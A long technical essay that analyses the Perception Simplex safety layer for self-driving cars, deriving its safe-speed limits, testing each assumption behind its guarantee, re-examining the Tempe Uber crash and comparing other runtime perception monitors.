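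In the model, an obstacle is a risk if the regions that it and the vehicle could reach overlap within the vehicle's stopping time. In a simplified version where the vehicle moves in a straight line, braking from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s² takes 2 seconds. Without braking, the vehicle would cover 30 m in that time, so its region includes the stopped car 20 m ahead. In general, the region extends $v^2/a$ ahead of the vehicle, twice the braking distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so the test detects a stationary obstacle well before the last moment for braking.

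Objects beside the road are harder to rule out. In those 2 seconds, a pedestrian running at 3 m/s could cover 6 m, so anyone within 6 m of the vehicle's path might enter it. But the safety layer does not identify the object as a pedestrian. If it has to allow for 10 m/s, the danger zone grows to 20 m, which on a city street includes the pavement, the parked cars and some of the buildings. Bansal and colleagues would accept any other model that is deterministic and conservative in the worst case.

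The whole decision fits into a short algorithm, which Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, write out for air taxis. It runs again whenever either list changes. An air taxi responds to danger by stopping its descent and hovering, but for a road vehicle the steps are:

1. Take the next obstacle on the safety layer's list.
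2. If the mission layer's list covers it, go on to the next obstacle.
3. If not, test it for collision risk. If it poses a risk, override the mission layer and brake.
4. If the list ends without an override, leave the mission layer in control.

In the example, the stopped car fails the coverage check and poses a risk, so the safety layer brakes. With a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, the vehicle travels 0.15 m before the brakes act and another 15 m while braking. It stops almost 5 m short of the car.

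### What the mission layer has to provide

The mission layer needs no redesign. It only has to make its perception results available to the safety layer. The group's experiments used Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, whose components already publish their results as messages that other programs can read. The vehicle's driving commands also have to pass through the safety layer before they reach the brakes, so that the safety layer can replace them.

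The safety layer has to read the list of objects that the planner uses, after every filter that could remove an object. In the Delray Beach crash, one sensor may have registered the truck before the rule for combining sensors discarded the detection. A safety layer that read the camera's list in that case might have found the truck on it and done nothing.

The coverage check needs a list of detected obstacles, but an end-to-end driving model has no separate planner and may not output such a list. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) was able to use one of these models, TransFuser++, because it outputs object detections as well as a path. However, nothing forces the path to avoid the detected objects, so a model of this kind could list an obstacle correctly and still steer into it, and the coverage check would find no fault.

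The mission layer can also, optionally, accept requests from the safety layer. Fog might invalidate the detector's guarantee even though neither layer has missed anything. Bansal and colleagues consider emergency braking too extreme in that case, so the safety layer can ask the mission layer to pull over instead. The vehicle then relies on unproven software to pull over while the detector's guarantee no longer applies.

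### When both layers report the obstacle

Step 2 skips every obstacle that the mission layer has detected, no matter how close it is. The safety layer therefore protects against a missed obstacle but not against a bad decision about an obstacle that both layers detect.

Bansal and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the vehicle. If the mission layer misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Braking may prevent the collision or at least reduce the speed of impact, and it gives the networks more time to detect the deer. Once they do, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the deer. Hitting it could be the least bad option if the alternative is a collision with other vehicles. The safety layer cannot compare paths, so it leaves the decision to the mission layer.

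The argument is reasonable for a deer in heavy traffic, but the rule also applies on an empty road. Failing to brake for a detected deer there is a planner mistake, and the safety layer will not correct it.

The algorithm as written also has no memory, so it can brake too late when the mission layer detects an obstacle only intermittently. Suppose the mission layer reports the stopped car at 20 m, does not slow down, and loses track of the car at 10 m. The safety layer starts braking only when the car disappears from the list. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs about 15 m to stop, so it hits the car at nearly 9 m/s. Such intermittent detection is realistic, because the camera system at Delray Beach did not track the truck consistently. A vehicle could avoid the collision by continuing to brake until the mission layer had reported the obstacle for some minimum time, or by checking that the mission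 layer was slowing down.

### The safe speed limit

Early detection is relative to speed, so the design has to limit how fast the vehicle can go. Let $D$ be the distance available for stopping, $L$ the longest delay between a sensor reading and the resulting brake command, and $a$ the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ covers $vL$ before the brakes act and $v^2/(2a)$ while braking, so at the highest safe speed

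$$D = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Multiplying by $2a$ and rearranging gives $v^2 + 2aLv - 2aD = 0$, and the positive solution of this quadratic equation is

$$v = -aL + \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD}.$$

With no delay, this reduces to the $v=\sqrt{2aD}$ of the car and the wall.

The distance $D$ comes from the detectability model. For the default LiDAR in the group's simulator, Bansal and colleagues derive the rule

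$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034,$$

with the obstacle's height $y$ and its distance $x$ from the sensor in metres. They set the obstacle height at 0.75 m, for the back of a saloon car. The algorithm then always detects the obstacle at distances up to $(0.75 + 0.034)/0.037$, or about 21.2 m. The LiDAR's own range is 100 m, which makes no difference here because the smaller of the two distances counts. A safety margin of 0.1 m leaves $D \approx 21.1$ m. With $a = 7.5$ m/s² and $L = 0.01$ s, the formula gives

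$$v = -0.075 + \sqrt{0.0056 + 316.3} \approx 17.71 \text{ m/s},$$

which is about 64 km/h or 40 mph.

The revised *Perception Simplex* text misplaces a term in the formula, which as printed gives about 17.78 m/s instead of the 17.71 m/s stated in the same text. The early version and the air-taxi paper print it correctly. The misprinted formula overstates the safe speed, and the error is small only because the assumed delay is so short.

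A limit of 64 km/h would be acceptable in most cities but not on a motorway. The three fatal Tesla crashes happened at around 70 mph (113 km/h). With this sensor, the vehicle needs about 60 m to guarantee a stop from 30 m/s (108 km/h), and at that distance the rule covers only obstacles at least 2.2 m tall. A safety layer with the same LiDAR might still have detected the trailers or the crash attenuator in time, but the theorem would not have guaranteed it.

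The limit falls quickly for lower obstacles. The same calculation gives 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) for an obstacle 0.5 m high and 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) for one 0.3 m high. A regulator who wanted protection against everything down to 0.1 m would have to accept about 26 km/h or require a denser LiDAR. Delay matters less than height over the likely range, since each extra tenth of a second lowers the limit by about 0.7 m/s. The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is still optimistic, as the group's own measurements show.

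The margin of 0.1 m also looks too small. The detectability rule measures distance from the LiDAR, but the bumper, which would hit the obstacle first, is perhaps 2 m ahead of a roof-mounted sensor on an ordinary car. Subtracting those 2 m lowers the limit to about 16.8 m/s. In its test on recorded traffic, the group also tolerated an overestimate of distance that comes to about 1.2 m at this range. Subtracting that as well lowers the limit to 16.3 m/s, or 59 km/h. The method still works with both corrections, since they only correct the value of $D$.

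### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Theorem 4 of *Perception Simplex* combines the detector, the decision rule and the speed limit. Under the theorem, the vehicle will not collide with a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has failed to detect if the detector's conditions are met, the vehicle stays at or below the safe speed limit, and the obstacle is at least as tall as the height used to calculate that limit.

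Depth Clustering detects the obstacle by the time it is at the guaranteed distance. The mission layer has missed it, so the coverage check finds a fault. If the vehicle is heading for the obstacle, their regions overlap, and the safety layer brakes. If the vehicle is travelling at or below the limit, it covers no more than $D$ during the delay and the braking, so it stops with at least the safety margin to spare.

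The collision-risk test allows for a moving obstacle, though every other step requires a stationary one. The safety layer will brake for a missed oncoming car, but the theorem does not guarantee that the vehicle can stop in time. The car covers part of the 21 m while the vehicle brakes, and may hit the vehicle after it has stopped. An obstacle moving away is harmless because it adds to the available distance, so Bansal and colleagues consider the guarantee directly applicable to motorways where a barrier separates opposing traffic. With the simulated LiDAR, however, the speed limit would exclude normal motorway driving.

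The theorem also applies only to "missed" obstacles, meaning those that stay off the mission layer's list from the guaranteed distance onward. It does not cover an obstacle that the mission layer reports and then loses at 10 m, or one that the mission layer reports but the vehicle still hits.

### The simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in LGSVL, a driving simulator from LG Electronics, with Apollo 5.0 as the mission layer and a simulated Lincoln MKZ as the vehicle. Each run began with the MKZ already moving towards a stationary vehicle in its path, which it had to pass without hitting. A run could end in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass. A safe stop meets the safety requirement but leaves the trip unfinished.

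They used eight initial speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and ten initial distances, from 10 to 100 m. They ran every combination ten times in each of three configurations, which makes 2,400 runs:

- Apollo drove alone, as a baseline.
- Apollo crashed at the start of the run, so the safety layer applied full braking immediately. This is the best that braking can achieve.
- Apollo drove, but an injected fault made the safety layer treat the stationary vehicle as missing from Apollo's list. The safety layer then braked when its own detector found the vehicle.

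About 0.3% of the runs were invalid because the vehicle became unstable at 35 or 40 m/s and left the road. Every combination had at least eight valid repetitions out of ten.

When the initial speed was below 17.71 m/s, the faulted system had the same outcomes as immediate full braking, even in the worst of the ten repetitions of each combination. Above that speed, collisions became more common, and the faulted system no longer matched immediate full braking.

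Some combinations end in a collision even with ideal braking, because the run starts too close to the obstacle. The braking distances show how many:

| Initial speed | Braking distance at 7.5 m/s² | Initial distances (of 10) that allow a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.7 m | 10 |
| 10 m/s | 6.7 m | 10 |
| 15 m/s | 15.0 m | 9 |
| 20 m/s | 26.7 m | 8 |
| 25 m/s | 41.7 m | 6 |
| 30 m/s | 60.0 m | 5 |
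| 35 m/s | 81.7 m | 2 |
| 40 m/s | 106.7 m | 0 |

Even with no delay, the vehicle can stop in at most 50 of the 80 combinations. If it starts at 15 m/s, 10 m from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s whatever the software does. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires the vehicle to be within the speed limit when the obstacle is still at the guaranteed distance. A run that starts 10 m away begins after that point.

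Most of the collisions above the limit are equally uninformative, because in 29 of those 50 combinations no system could stop the vehicle in time. In the other 21, late detection could cause the collision. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that starts 30 m from the obstacle can stop if it brakes at once. If the detector finds the obstacle only at the guaranteed 21.2 m, the vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s.

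Even so, the faulted system stopped safely in some runs above the limit. Bansal and colleagues give several reasons. The algorithm often detects an obstacle from further away than the detectability model guarantees. False positives sometimes happened to help by making the vehicle brake early. When a run started far from the obstacle, Apollo often slowed the vehicle independently before the safety layer acted.

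Apollo's slowing down complicates the test, because Apollo may have been responding to the obstacle it had supposedly missed. The fault was in the comparison between the layers, so Apollo's own perception was presumably still working. A mission layer that had really missed the obstacle might have kept its speed or, like the Tesla at Mountain View, accelerated.

Acceleration matters because the runs did not enforce the speed limit. Bansal and colleagues sorted the runs by initial speed, but a vehicle that started at 15 m/s, 100 m from the obstacle, could accelerate past 17.71 m/s before it reached the guaranteed distance. The real design must keep the vehicle below the limit at all times, which the experiment did not test.

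The tests also leave the exact limit of 17.71 m/s unchecked, because the nearest speeds tested were 15 and 20 m/s. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs about 15.2 m to stop and has 21.1 m available, so it would have stopped in time even if the brakes had delivered only 5.4 m/s² instead of 7.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the results substantiate the limit, but the results would fit a limit of 16 m/s just as well. Runs at 17 and 18 m/s would have been much more useful than runs at 40 m/s, where the vehicle can't stop in time under any combination.

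The early version of the paper includes a fourth configuration, with both layers active and no injected fault. The combined system was safer than Apollo alone and could still pass the stationary vehicle. But it could still collide when Apollo detected the obstacle and failed to avoid it, as step 2 of the algorithm implies.

### An obstacle in the next lane

A usable safety layer has to let the vehicle drive past nearby objects that are not in its way. Bansal and colleagues tested this with the stationary vehicle in an adjacent lane. The simulated car started 50 m away at 1 m/s. They injected no fault and compared the car's speed under Apollo alone and under both layers.

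The safety layer caused a little extra braking. The only significant difference came about 2 seconds into the run, when Depth Clustering had detected the obstacle but Apollo had not. Once Apollo's list included the obstacle, the safety layer released the brakes. Brief false positives also had little effect on speed, because the override ended as soon as the false detection disappeared. The algorithm's lack of memory helps here, although it makes the algorithm weak against intermittent detection.

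The results are much worse when the mission layer never detects the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2026 in another simulator, CARLA, with TransFuser++ as the mission layer. They recorded the model's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. This fault is more convincing than the one in the Apollo runs because the replayed commands cannot respond to the obstacle.

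When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle collided in all ten runs with the mission layer alone and in none with Perception Simplex. The ten runs replayed the same approach, so they are close to a single test, but the result matches the theorem's prediction. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, neither system had a collision. With the mission layer alone, the vehicle finished its route every time, in about 10.5 seconds. With Perception Simplex, it finished one run in ten, in 15.3 seconds.

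The experiment ended each run as soon as emergency braking stopped the vehicle, so it could not show whether the vehicle would have set off again. Under the published decision rule, it probably would not have, because the obstacle was still missing from the mission layer's list and close to the vehicle's path, and the safety layer could not confirm that the way ahead was clear without lane information.

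## Testing the guarantee, assumption by assumption

A vehicle that stops for a parked car in the next lane is unhelpful but safe, as long as the guarantee behind the stop holds. In full, the argument for that guarantee has seven premises:

1. Every laser beam gives a true reading of the first solid thing it meets.
2. The safety layer finishes its work, and its messages arrive, within a known time.
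3. The brakes deliver the deceleration used in the calculation.
4. The obstacle is at least as tall as a height that some rule has fixed.
5. The obstacle is stationary.
6. Stopping leaves the vehicle safe.
7. The danger comes from an obstacle that the mission layer has missed.

Theorem 4 requires only premises 1 to 5, but a vehicle could satisfy all five and still be dangerous if it stopped in the path of a lorry or hit something its mission layer had detected.

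The formula for the safe speed limit can quantify many of the doubts. With the published inputs (a stopping distance of 21.1 m, a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking of 7.5 m/s²), it gives a limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

### Fog, dark surfaces and the blind zone

Light fades exponentially as it travels through murky air. After a distance $R$, the share that remains is $e^{-\sigma R}$, where $\sigma$ is the attenuation coefficient of the air. Bansal and colleagues reason that a LiDAR needs the same minimum share in any weather, so the product $\sigma R$ at the limit of its range stays constant:

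$$R_{\text{now}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{clear}}}{\sigma_{\text{now}}}\,R_{\text{clear}}.$$

With typical coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, the range shrinks to a tenth of its clear-air value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog.

Haze cuts the simulated sensor's range from 100 m in clear weather to 10 m. That is shorter than the 21.2 m at which the detector is certain to find a car, so the sensor's range now determines the speed limit, which falls to 12.1 m/s (44 km/h).

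In dense fog, the sensor's range drops to 1 m. The formula still gives a speed limit of 3.6 m/s (13 km/h), but the guarantee no longer holds. Condition C3 requires at least one beam to return from the ground, and the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m away, beyond the sensor's range. Software that calculated the limit from range alone would still let the vehicle drive at 13 km/h, without the guarantee.

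The failure would also go undetected. A LiDAR that gets no returns produces an empty list of obstacles, as it would on an open road, and the coverage check finds no fault. Bansal and colleagues treat recognizing bad weather as a separate problem with existing solutions. One simple check would be to monitor the lowest beams, which should hit the road at a known distance, and to withdraw the guarantee when their returns stop.

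A person or a system then has to act on the result. When Uber's self-driving unit was testing cars in Arizona in 2018, it excluded heavy rain and snow. According to the NTSB, the software would not engage outside the mapped routes, but the human operator was responsible for following the weather rule.

The tenfold and hundredfold reductions are probably too pessimistic. The paper gives the coefficients without units, but its formula for them uses visibility in kilometres, which implies a loss per kilometre. Over 100 m of clear air, a coefficient of 0.1 per kilometre removes only 1% of the light. The rule therefore assumes that a LiDAR can never tolerate a loss of more than 1%, even when the reflection from a nearby object is strong. It also leaves out the spreading of reflected light, which is the main reason returns weaken with distance in clear air.

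In a standard range equation for a large matt surface, which includes both effects, the returning power is proportional to $e^{-2\sigma R}/R^2$. With the same coefficients, a 100 m sensor has a range of about 92 m in haze and 57 m in fog. Both exceed 21.2 m, so the speed limit would not change. But the fog coefficient of 10 per kilometre corresponds to a visibility of about 400 m, which few drivers would call dense fog. At a visibility of 50 m, the range falls to about 20 m, which is below 21.2 m.

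These figures are optimistic because the equation ignores light that droplets scatter straight back. That light can register as a false early return and replace the reading from the obstacle behind the droplets. The answer for haze could therefore be 12 m/s or nearly 18 m/s, and finding out which requires measuring a particular sensor in controlled fog. Bansal and colleagues call their version a rule of thumb and leave the accurate calculation to later work. Their test on recorded traffic covered only clear weather.

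Dark surfaces seem less of a problem at these distances. In clear air, range varies with the square root of the share of light a surface reflects. An obstacle would have to reflect about 1/22 as much light as the target used for the 100 m rating before the sensor lost it at 21.2 m. Glass and polished metal are worse, because the beam can pass through or bounce away, and a stronger laser does not fix that. Someone could also deceive the sensor, but Bansal and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. They accept that they cannot remove the weakness in condition C1 while the safety layer depends on LiDAR alone, and they propose adding other sensors with their own verifiable algorithms.

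The 3.9 m blind zone matters in clear weather too. A vehicle that starts braking at the last safe moment is still moving at about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) when the obstacle comes within 3.9 m of the sensor. The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the safety layer detects the obstacle at every distance up to the guaranteed detection distance, but the detectability model does not cover the last 3.9 m. If the safety layer dropped the obstacle from its list there, the published decision rule would release the brakes.

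This may never happen in practice, since a car 3 m away fills much of the scan, and there was no sign of it in the simulated stops below the speed limit, but the theorem still needs fixing. Low-mounted LiDARs, which Bansal and colleagues suggest for nearby obstacles, would fix it if somebody proved a detectability model for them. A simpler fix is to keep braking until the vehicle has stopped, though this makes false alarms more disruptive.

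### Whether the safety layer is fast enough

The published calculation uses a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the worst-case delays Bansal and colleagues measured add up to 48.2 ms. Their obstacle detector took 7.3 ms on average and 38.4 ms at worst. The programs that compare the lists, assess the risk and issue the override took 0.4 ms on average and 9.8 ms at worst, so the 10 ms covers only these programs.

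Using 48.2 ms lowers the speed limit from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s. The measurements also exclude time spent waiting for input. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second can take another 100 ms to sweep past an obstacle that has just come into range, which lowers the limit to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). The limit falls only slightly because braking takes up most of the stopping distance.

However, a denser sensor would slow the detector. The simulated LiDAR has 32 beams and takes readings 1° apart, producing 11,520 points per rotation. Waymo's main LiDAR produces about 169,600, and Bansal and colleagues cite 40 ms to process a scan of that size on one core of an embedded processor. If the worst case were again about five times the typical one, detection alone could take about 210 ms. The denser scan would also extend the guaranteed detection distance, so the vehicle might still gain overall, but an engineer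 cannot assume the denser sensor's range together with the simulated sensor's shorter delay.

Old data can also cause false alarms in the coverage check. The slowest runs of the mission layer's perception took 132 ms, during which a vehicle at the speed limit travels 2.3 m. Unless the software corrects for this, a correctly detected car appears 2.3 m too far away on the mission layer's list. If the check used the tolerance from the test on recorded traffic, which is about 1.2 m at that distance, it would report a fault and might brake unnecessarily.

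Bansal and colleagues assume that all communication is real-time and lossless, and they point to earlier work on timing. To discharge that assumption, an engineer would have to prove an upper limit on the time from the laser pulse to the brake command, including the case where every program takes as long as it can at the same moment. On a processor where urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, a standard test computes a task's longest response time $W$ from

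$$W=C+\sum_j\left\lceil\frac{W}{T_j}\right\rceil C_j.$$

$C$ is the longest time the task needs by itself, and each more urgent task $j$ runs for up to $C_j$ in every period $T_j$. The brackets round up to a whole number of interruptions. $W$ appears on both sides because a task that takes longer is interrupted more times, so the engineer starts with $W=C$ and repeats the calculation until the value stops changing.

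Suppose the detector needs 38.4 ms and shares its processor with a steering program that runs for 10 ms in every 20. Successive estimates of the detector's worst-case response time are 38.4, 58.4, 68.4 and 78.4 ms, after which the estimate stops changing. The worst case has doubled even though the detector's code is unchanged. A mission layer on the same processor could delay the detector far more, so the safety layer needs either its own hardware or a proof that it always gets its share of processor time.

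The test also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The longest time that Bansal and colleagues observed was 38.4 ms, but the program might take longer in other runs. The network that carries the messages needs its own limit on delay, and the brakes need a safe response when a message fails to arrive.

### Brakes, slopes and wet roads

Braking of 7.5 m/s² is a reasonable figure for a good car on a dry road. The police estimated that Uber's Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², at the site of the Tempe crash.

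If wet tyres limit braking to 5 m/s², the speed limit falls to 14.5 m/s (52 km/h). A vehicle travelling at the dry-road limit would need about 31.5 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The theorem formally covers this case because it requires the deceleration achievable in current conditions, but it does not provide a way to determine that value. The manufacturer can always assume a wet road, or the vehicle can estimate its grip as it drives, as one of the later designs does.

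Hills have a similar effect. On an 8° descent, gravity reduces the available deceleration from 7.5 to about 6.1 m/s².

The formula also assumes full braking from the first instant, but braking force takes time to build up. If deceleration rises steadily, the build-up adds roughly as much stopping distance as a delay half as long. Uber's software limited the rise to 5 m/s³ at the time of the crash, so reaching 7.5 m/s² would take 1.5 seconds. The company later raised that limit to 20 m/s³. A safety layer would not have to use either figure, but the difference between them affects the speed limit more than all the computing delays together.

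| Change to the published calculation | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Measured worst-case computing time | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| The same, plus one LiDAR rotation | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| Braking builds up at 20 m/s³ | 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |
| 8° descent | 15.9 m/s (57 km/h) |
| Wet road, 5 m/s² | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³ | 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) |
| Haze, by the paper's rule | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
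| Snow, 2 m/s² | 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) |

With a wet road, the measured computing time, one LiDAR rotation and the faster build-up, the vehicle's maximum speed is about 13.2 m/s, or 48 km/h. The method still works with these corrections, but the vehicle is now too slow for many main roads.

### Who decides how small an obstacle can be

Bansal and colleagues leave the minimum height to a regulator and imagine a road safety rule requiring every vehicle and structure on the road to exceed it. Such a rule could work for trailers and crash barriers, but not for a fallen exhaust pipe or a dog.

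The guarantee would cover a person lying in the road, about 0.25 m high, only up to 7.7 m away, so the vehicle could travel no faster than about 38 km/h. A regulator who set the minimum obstacle height at 0.75 m, as in the published calculation, would be deciding that the guarantee need not cover that person. An explicit limit is an advantage over a neural network with no known limit, but choosing it is still difficult. The guarantee would also not cover a hole in the road, whatever minimum height the regulator chose.

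The guarantee needs a minimum obstacle width as well as a minimum height. At 21.2 m, the simulated LiDAR's readings are 37 cm apart, so the theorem covers only obstacles at least that wide. A bollard, a bicycle seen from behind and perhaps a slim pedestrian seen from the side could fall between two readings. For a post 20 cm wide, the guaranteed distance is about 11.5 m and the speed limit is 13 m/s (47 km/h). The published limit of 17.7 m/s is too high for narrow obstacles because it was calculated for the back of a car.

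### Pedestrians and oncoming cars

The guarantee assumes a stationary obstacle, but the same reasoning covers some moving ones. Suppose a pedestrian walks across the road at 1.5 m/s, in view the whole time. A vehicle at the speed limit needs 2.4 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian moves 3.5 m sideways but no closer along the road. If the collision-risk test includes people who are still 3.5 m from the vehicle's path, the vehicle stops short of the crossing point wherever the pedestrian is by then.

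The guarantee fails if the pedestrian appears late. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead, the vehicle hits them at about 13 m/s even with perfect detection. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at no more than 12.1 m/s, the same limit as in haze, because both cases leave 10 m of clear view. A speed limit that accounted for parked vans would protect pedestrians more than a better detector could.

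Obstacles that appear late also limit the claim by Bansal and colleagues that the vehicle trivially avoids any obstacle moving away from it. The claim is true of a car that was in view at the guaranteed distance. But if a car cuts in 8 m ahead and then brakes hard, the vehicle may hit it even though the car was moving away at first.

An oncoming car is a much harder case. If it approaches at 50 km/h in the vehicle's lane and neither its driver nor the mission layer reacts, the vehicle can stop before the car arrives only if it was travelling at 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) or less, and even then the car hits it. At the published limit, the safety layer's braking reduces the closing speed from about 32 to 26 m/s. This makes the impact less severe, as Bansal and colleagues say, but no rule about one vehicle's brakes can prevent the collision. A proof for moving traffic needs an assumption about what other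 drivers will do, and some other monitors include one.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, and fail-operational if it continues its task despite the fault. Perception Simplex is fail-safe, and its safe state is a stop, which may not be safe on a motorway.

Suppose a vehicle with a better sensor is traveling at 30 m/s, with another car 30 m (one second) behind it. If the vehicle brakes at 7.5 m/s² and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 11 m/s (40 km/h). With equal braking, the driver behind avoids a collision only if the gap in seconds is at least as long as their reaction time, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

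The rear-end collision may still be better than hitting a real obstacle at full speed, but if the detected obstacle was only a cloud of spray, the safety layer caused the only collision. Theorem 4 does not cover that collision, because it is limited to collisions with missed obstacles.

How often that would happen depends on the false-alarm rate, which Bansal and colleagues do not report. At ten scans a second, a detector processes 36,000 scans an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 scans would mean one every 2.8 hours. Most would do little harm under the published decision rule. A false obstacle that lasts one scan triggers braking for a tenth of a second, which slows the car by at most 2.7 km/h. One that lasts a full second, such as a plume of steam, slows it by up to 27 km/h. Braking to a complete stop after every override would close the gap in the blind zone, but it would turn every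 brief false alarm into an emergency stop in traffic.

According to the NTSB, Uber's engineers made their software suppress emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard because false alarms could have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the human operator take over. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. These figures are consistent with the worry that automated cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind, but they don't prove it, because the NTSB gives neither the cause of each crash nor the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

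Bansal and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that an override limited to a full stop can make the vehicle overly conservative. Stopping is usually acceptable for a low-speed shuttle in a city, but for a lorry in the fast lane, the guarantee would also need to cover the traffic behind.

### Whether it would have prevented the Tempe crash

Premise 7 limits the safety layer to obstacles that the mission layer has missed. One of the four crashes in the survey that motivated the design happened in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show.

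The NTSB reconstructed what the software recorded. The distances below are estimates from the speeds in its timeline.

| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 109 m | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other | Treated as static |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Static, then travelling in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 73 to 52 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Static or in the next lane |
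| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Static, then travelling in the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Partly on the path; plan to steer around |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | Fully on the path; braking suppressed for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | Alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |

The sensors worked, but the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

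The coverage check ignores classification and tests only whether the mission layer's list contains an object at the obstacle's location. The list contained one from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected the pedestrian. A safety layer that followed the published rule would therefore have found no obstacle existence fault and would not have braked.

A different list might change that answer. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software did not treat an object classed as "other" as a possible obstacle unless it was directly on the car's path. If the safety layer had read the list after that filter, the woman would sometimes have been missing from it. Bansal and colleagues presumably mean this when their survey describes the perception system as ignoring her existence.

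Even so, the override would probably not have prevented the collision. At the car's speed of about 20 m/s, the simplified collision-risk test covers the next 53 m. She came within that distance about 2.7 seconds before impact, and a tenth of a second later the software classified her as a bicycle, which put her back on the list. The safety layer would therefore have braked for at most a tenth of a second. If it had kept braking, the car would have stopped about 25 m before reaching her. The decision rule's lack of memory thus matters as much here as the definition of a fault.

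Bansal and colleagues intend the override to end this way, as in their deer example. Their general principle is that overrides should apply only to the kinds of fault the safety layer can verify. The principle is consistent, but at Tempe it would have returned control to software that had detected the woman and was about to hit her.

The Volvo's own emergency braking, a cruder system that Uber's software switched off in autonomous mode, might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that this system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse. Unlike Perception Simplex, emergency braking does not depend on whether the main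 software has also listed the obstacle.

The companies said they switched it off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. A separate safety layer would face the second problem in any car, so the design has to define the layer's authority over the brakes.

After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on priorities for the brakes and left the Volvo system on. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. When it ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of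 impact. Uber had revised that software with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a pedestrian in a situation its designers had not anticipated.

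## Other runtime monitors and what each takes on trust

Comparing two lists of obstacles would probably not have saved the pedestrian at Tempe. Other runtime monitors check, for example, whether the sensors agree, whether raw measurements support the planned action, or whether the plan leaves enough room if another driver brakes. Every monitor relies on some of its inputs being correct and can't detect errors in them.

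### Comparing the modules with each other

If a LiDAR detector reports four obstacles and a camera detector reports three on the same stretch of road, at least one detector is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) builds a monitor out of many such comparisons. The monitor uses only each module's outputs, so it works for both neural networks and classical algorithms.

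Engineers first list the ways each module can fail. They then write diagnostic tests, each covering a few of these failure modes and returning "pass" or "fail". A diagnostic graph records which test covers which failure mode. One failed test shows that something is wrong, but the monitor has to infer which module is faulty from the whole pattern of results, called the syndrome.

Their smallest example has three modules: a LiDAR detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that merges the two lists of obstacles. One test compares the LiDAR list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the merged one. Suppose the tests are ideal, so that each fails whenever either of its two lists is wrong:

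| Faulty modules | LiDAR against camera | Camera against fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| LiDAR | Fail | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail |
| Fusion | Pass | Fail |
| Any two, or all three | Fail | Fail |

If at most one module is faulty, each syndrome has exactly one explanation, and two failed tests mean the camera detector is at fault. If two modules can be faulty at once, two failed tests have four possible explanations.

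The deterministic version of the monitor picks the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Let $f_i$ be 1 if failure mode $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $S_k$ be the set of failure modes that test $k$ covers. The monitor then solves

$$\min \sum_i f_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S_k} f_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every failed test } k.$$

In the example it blames the camera, which is wrong if the LiDAR and fusion modules failed together.

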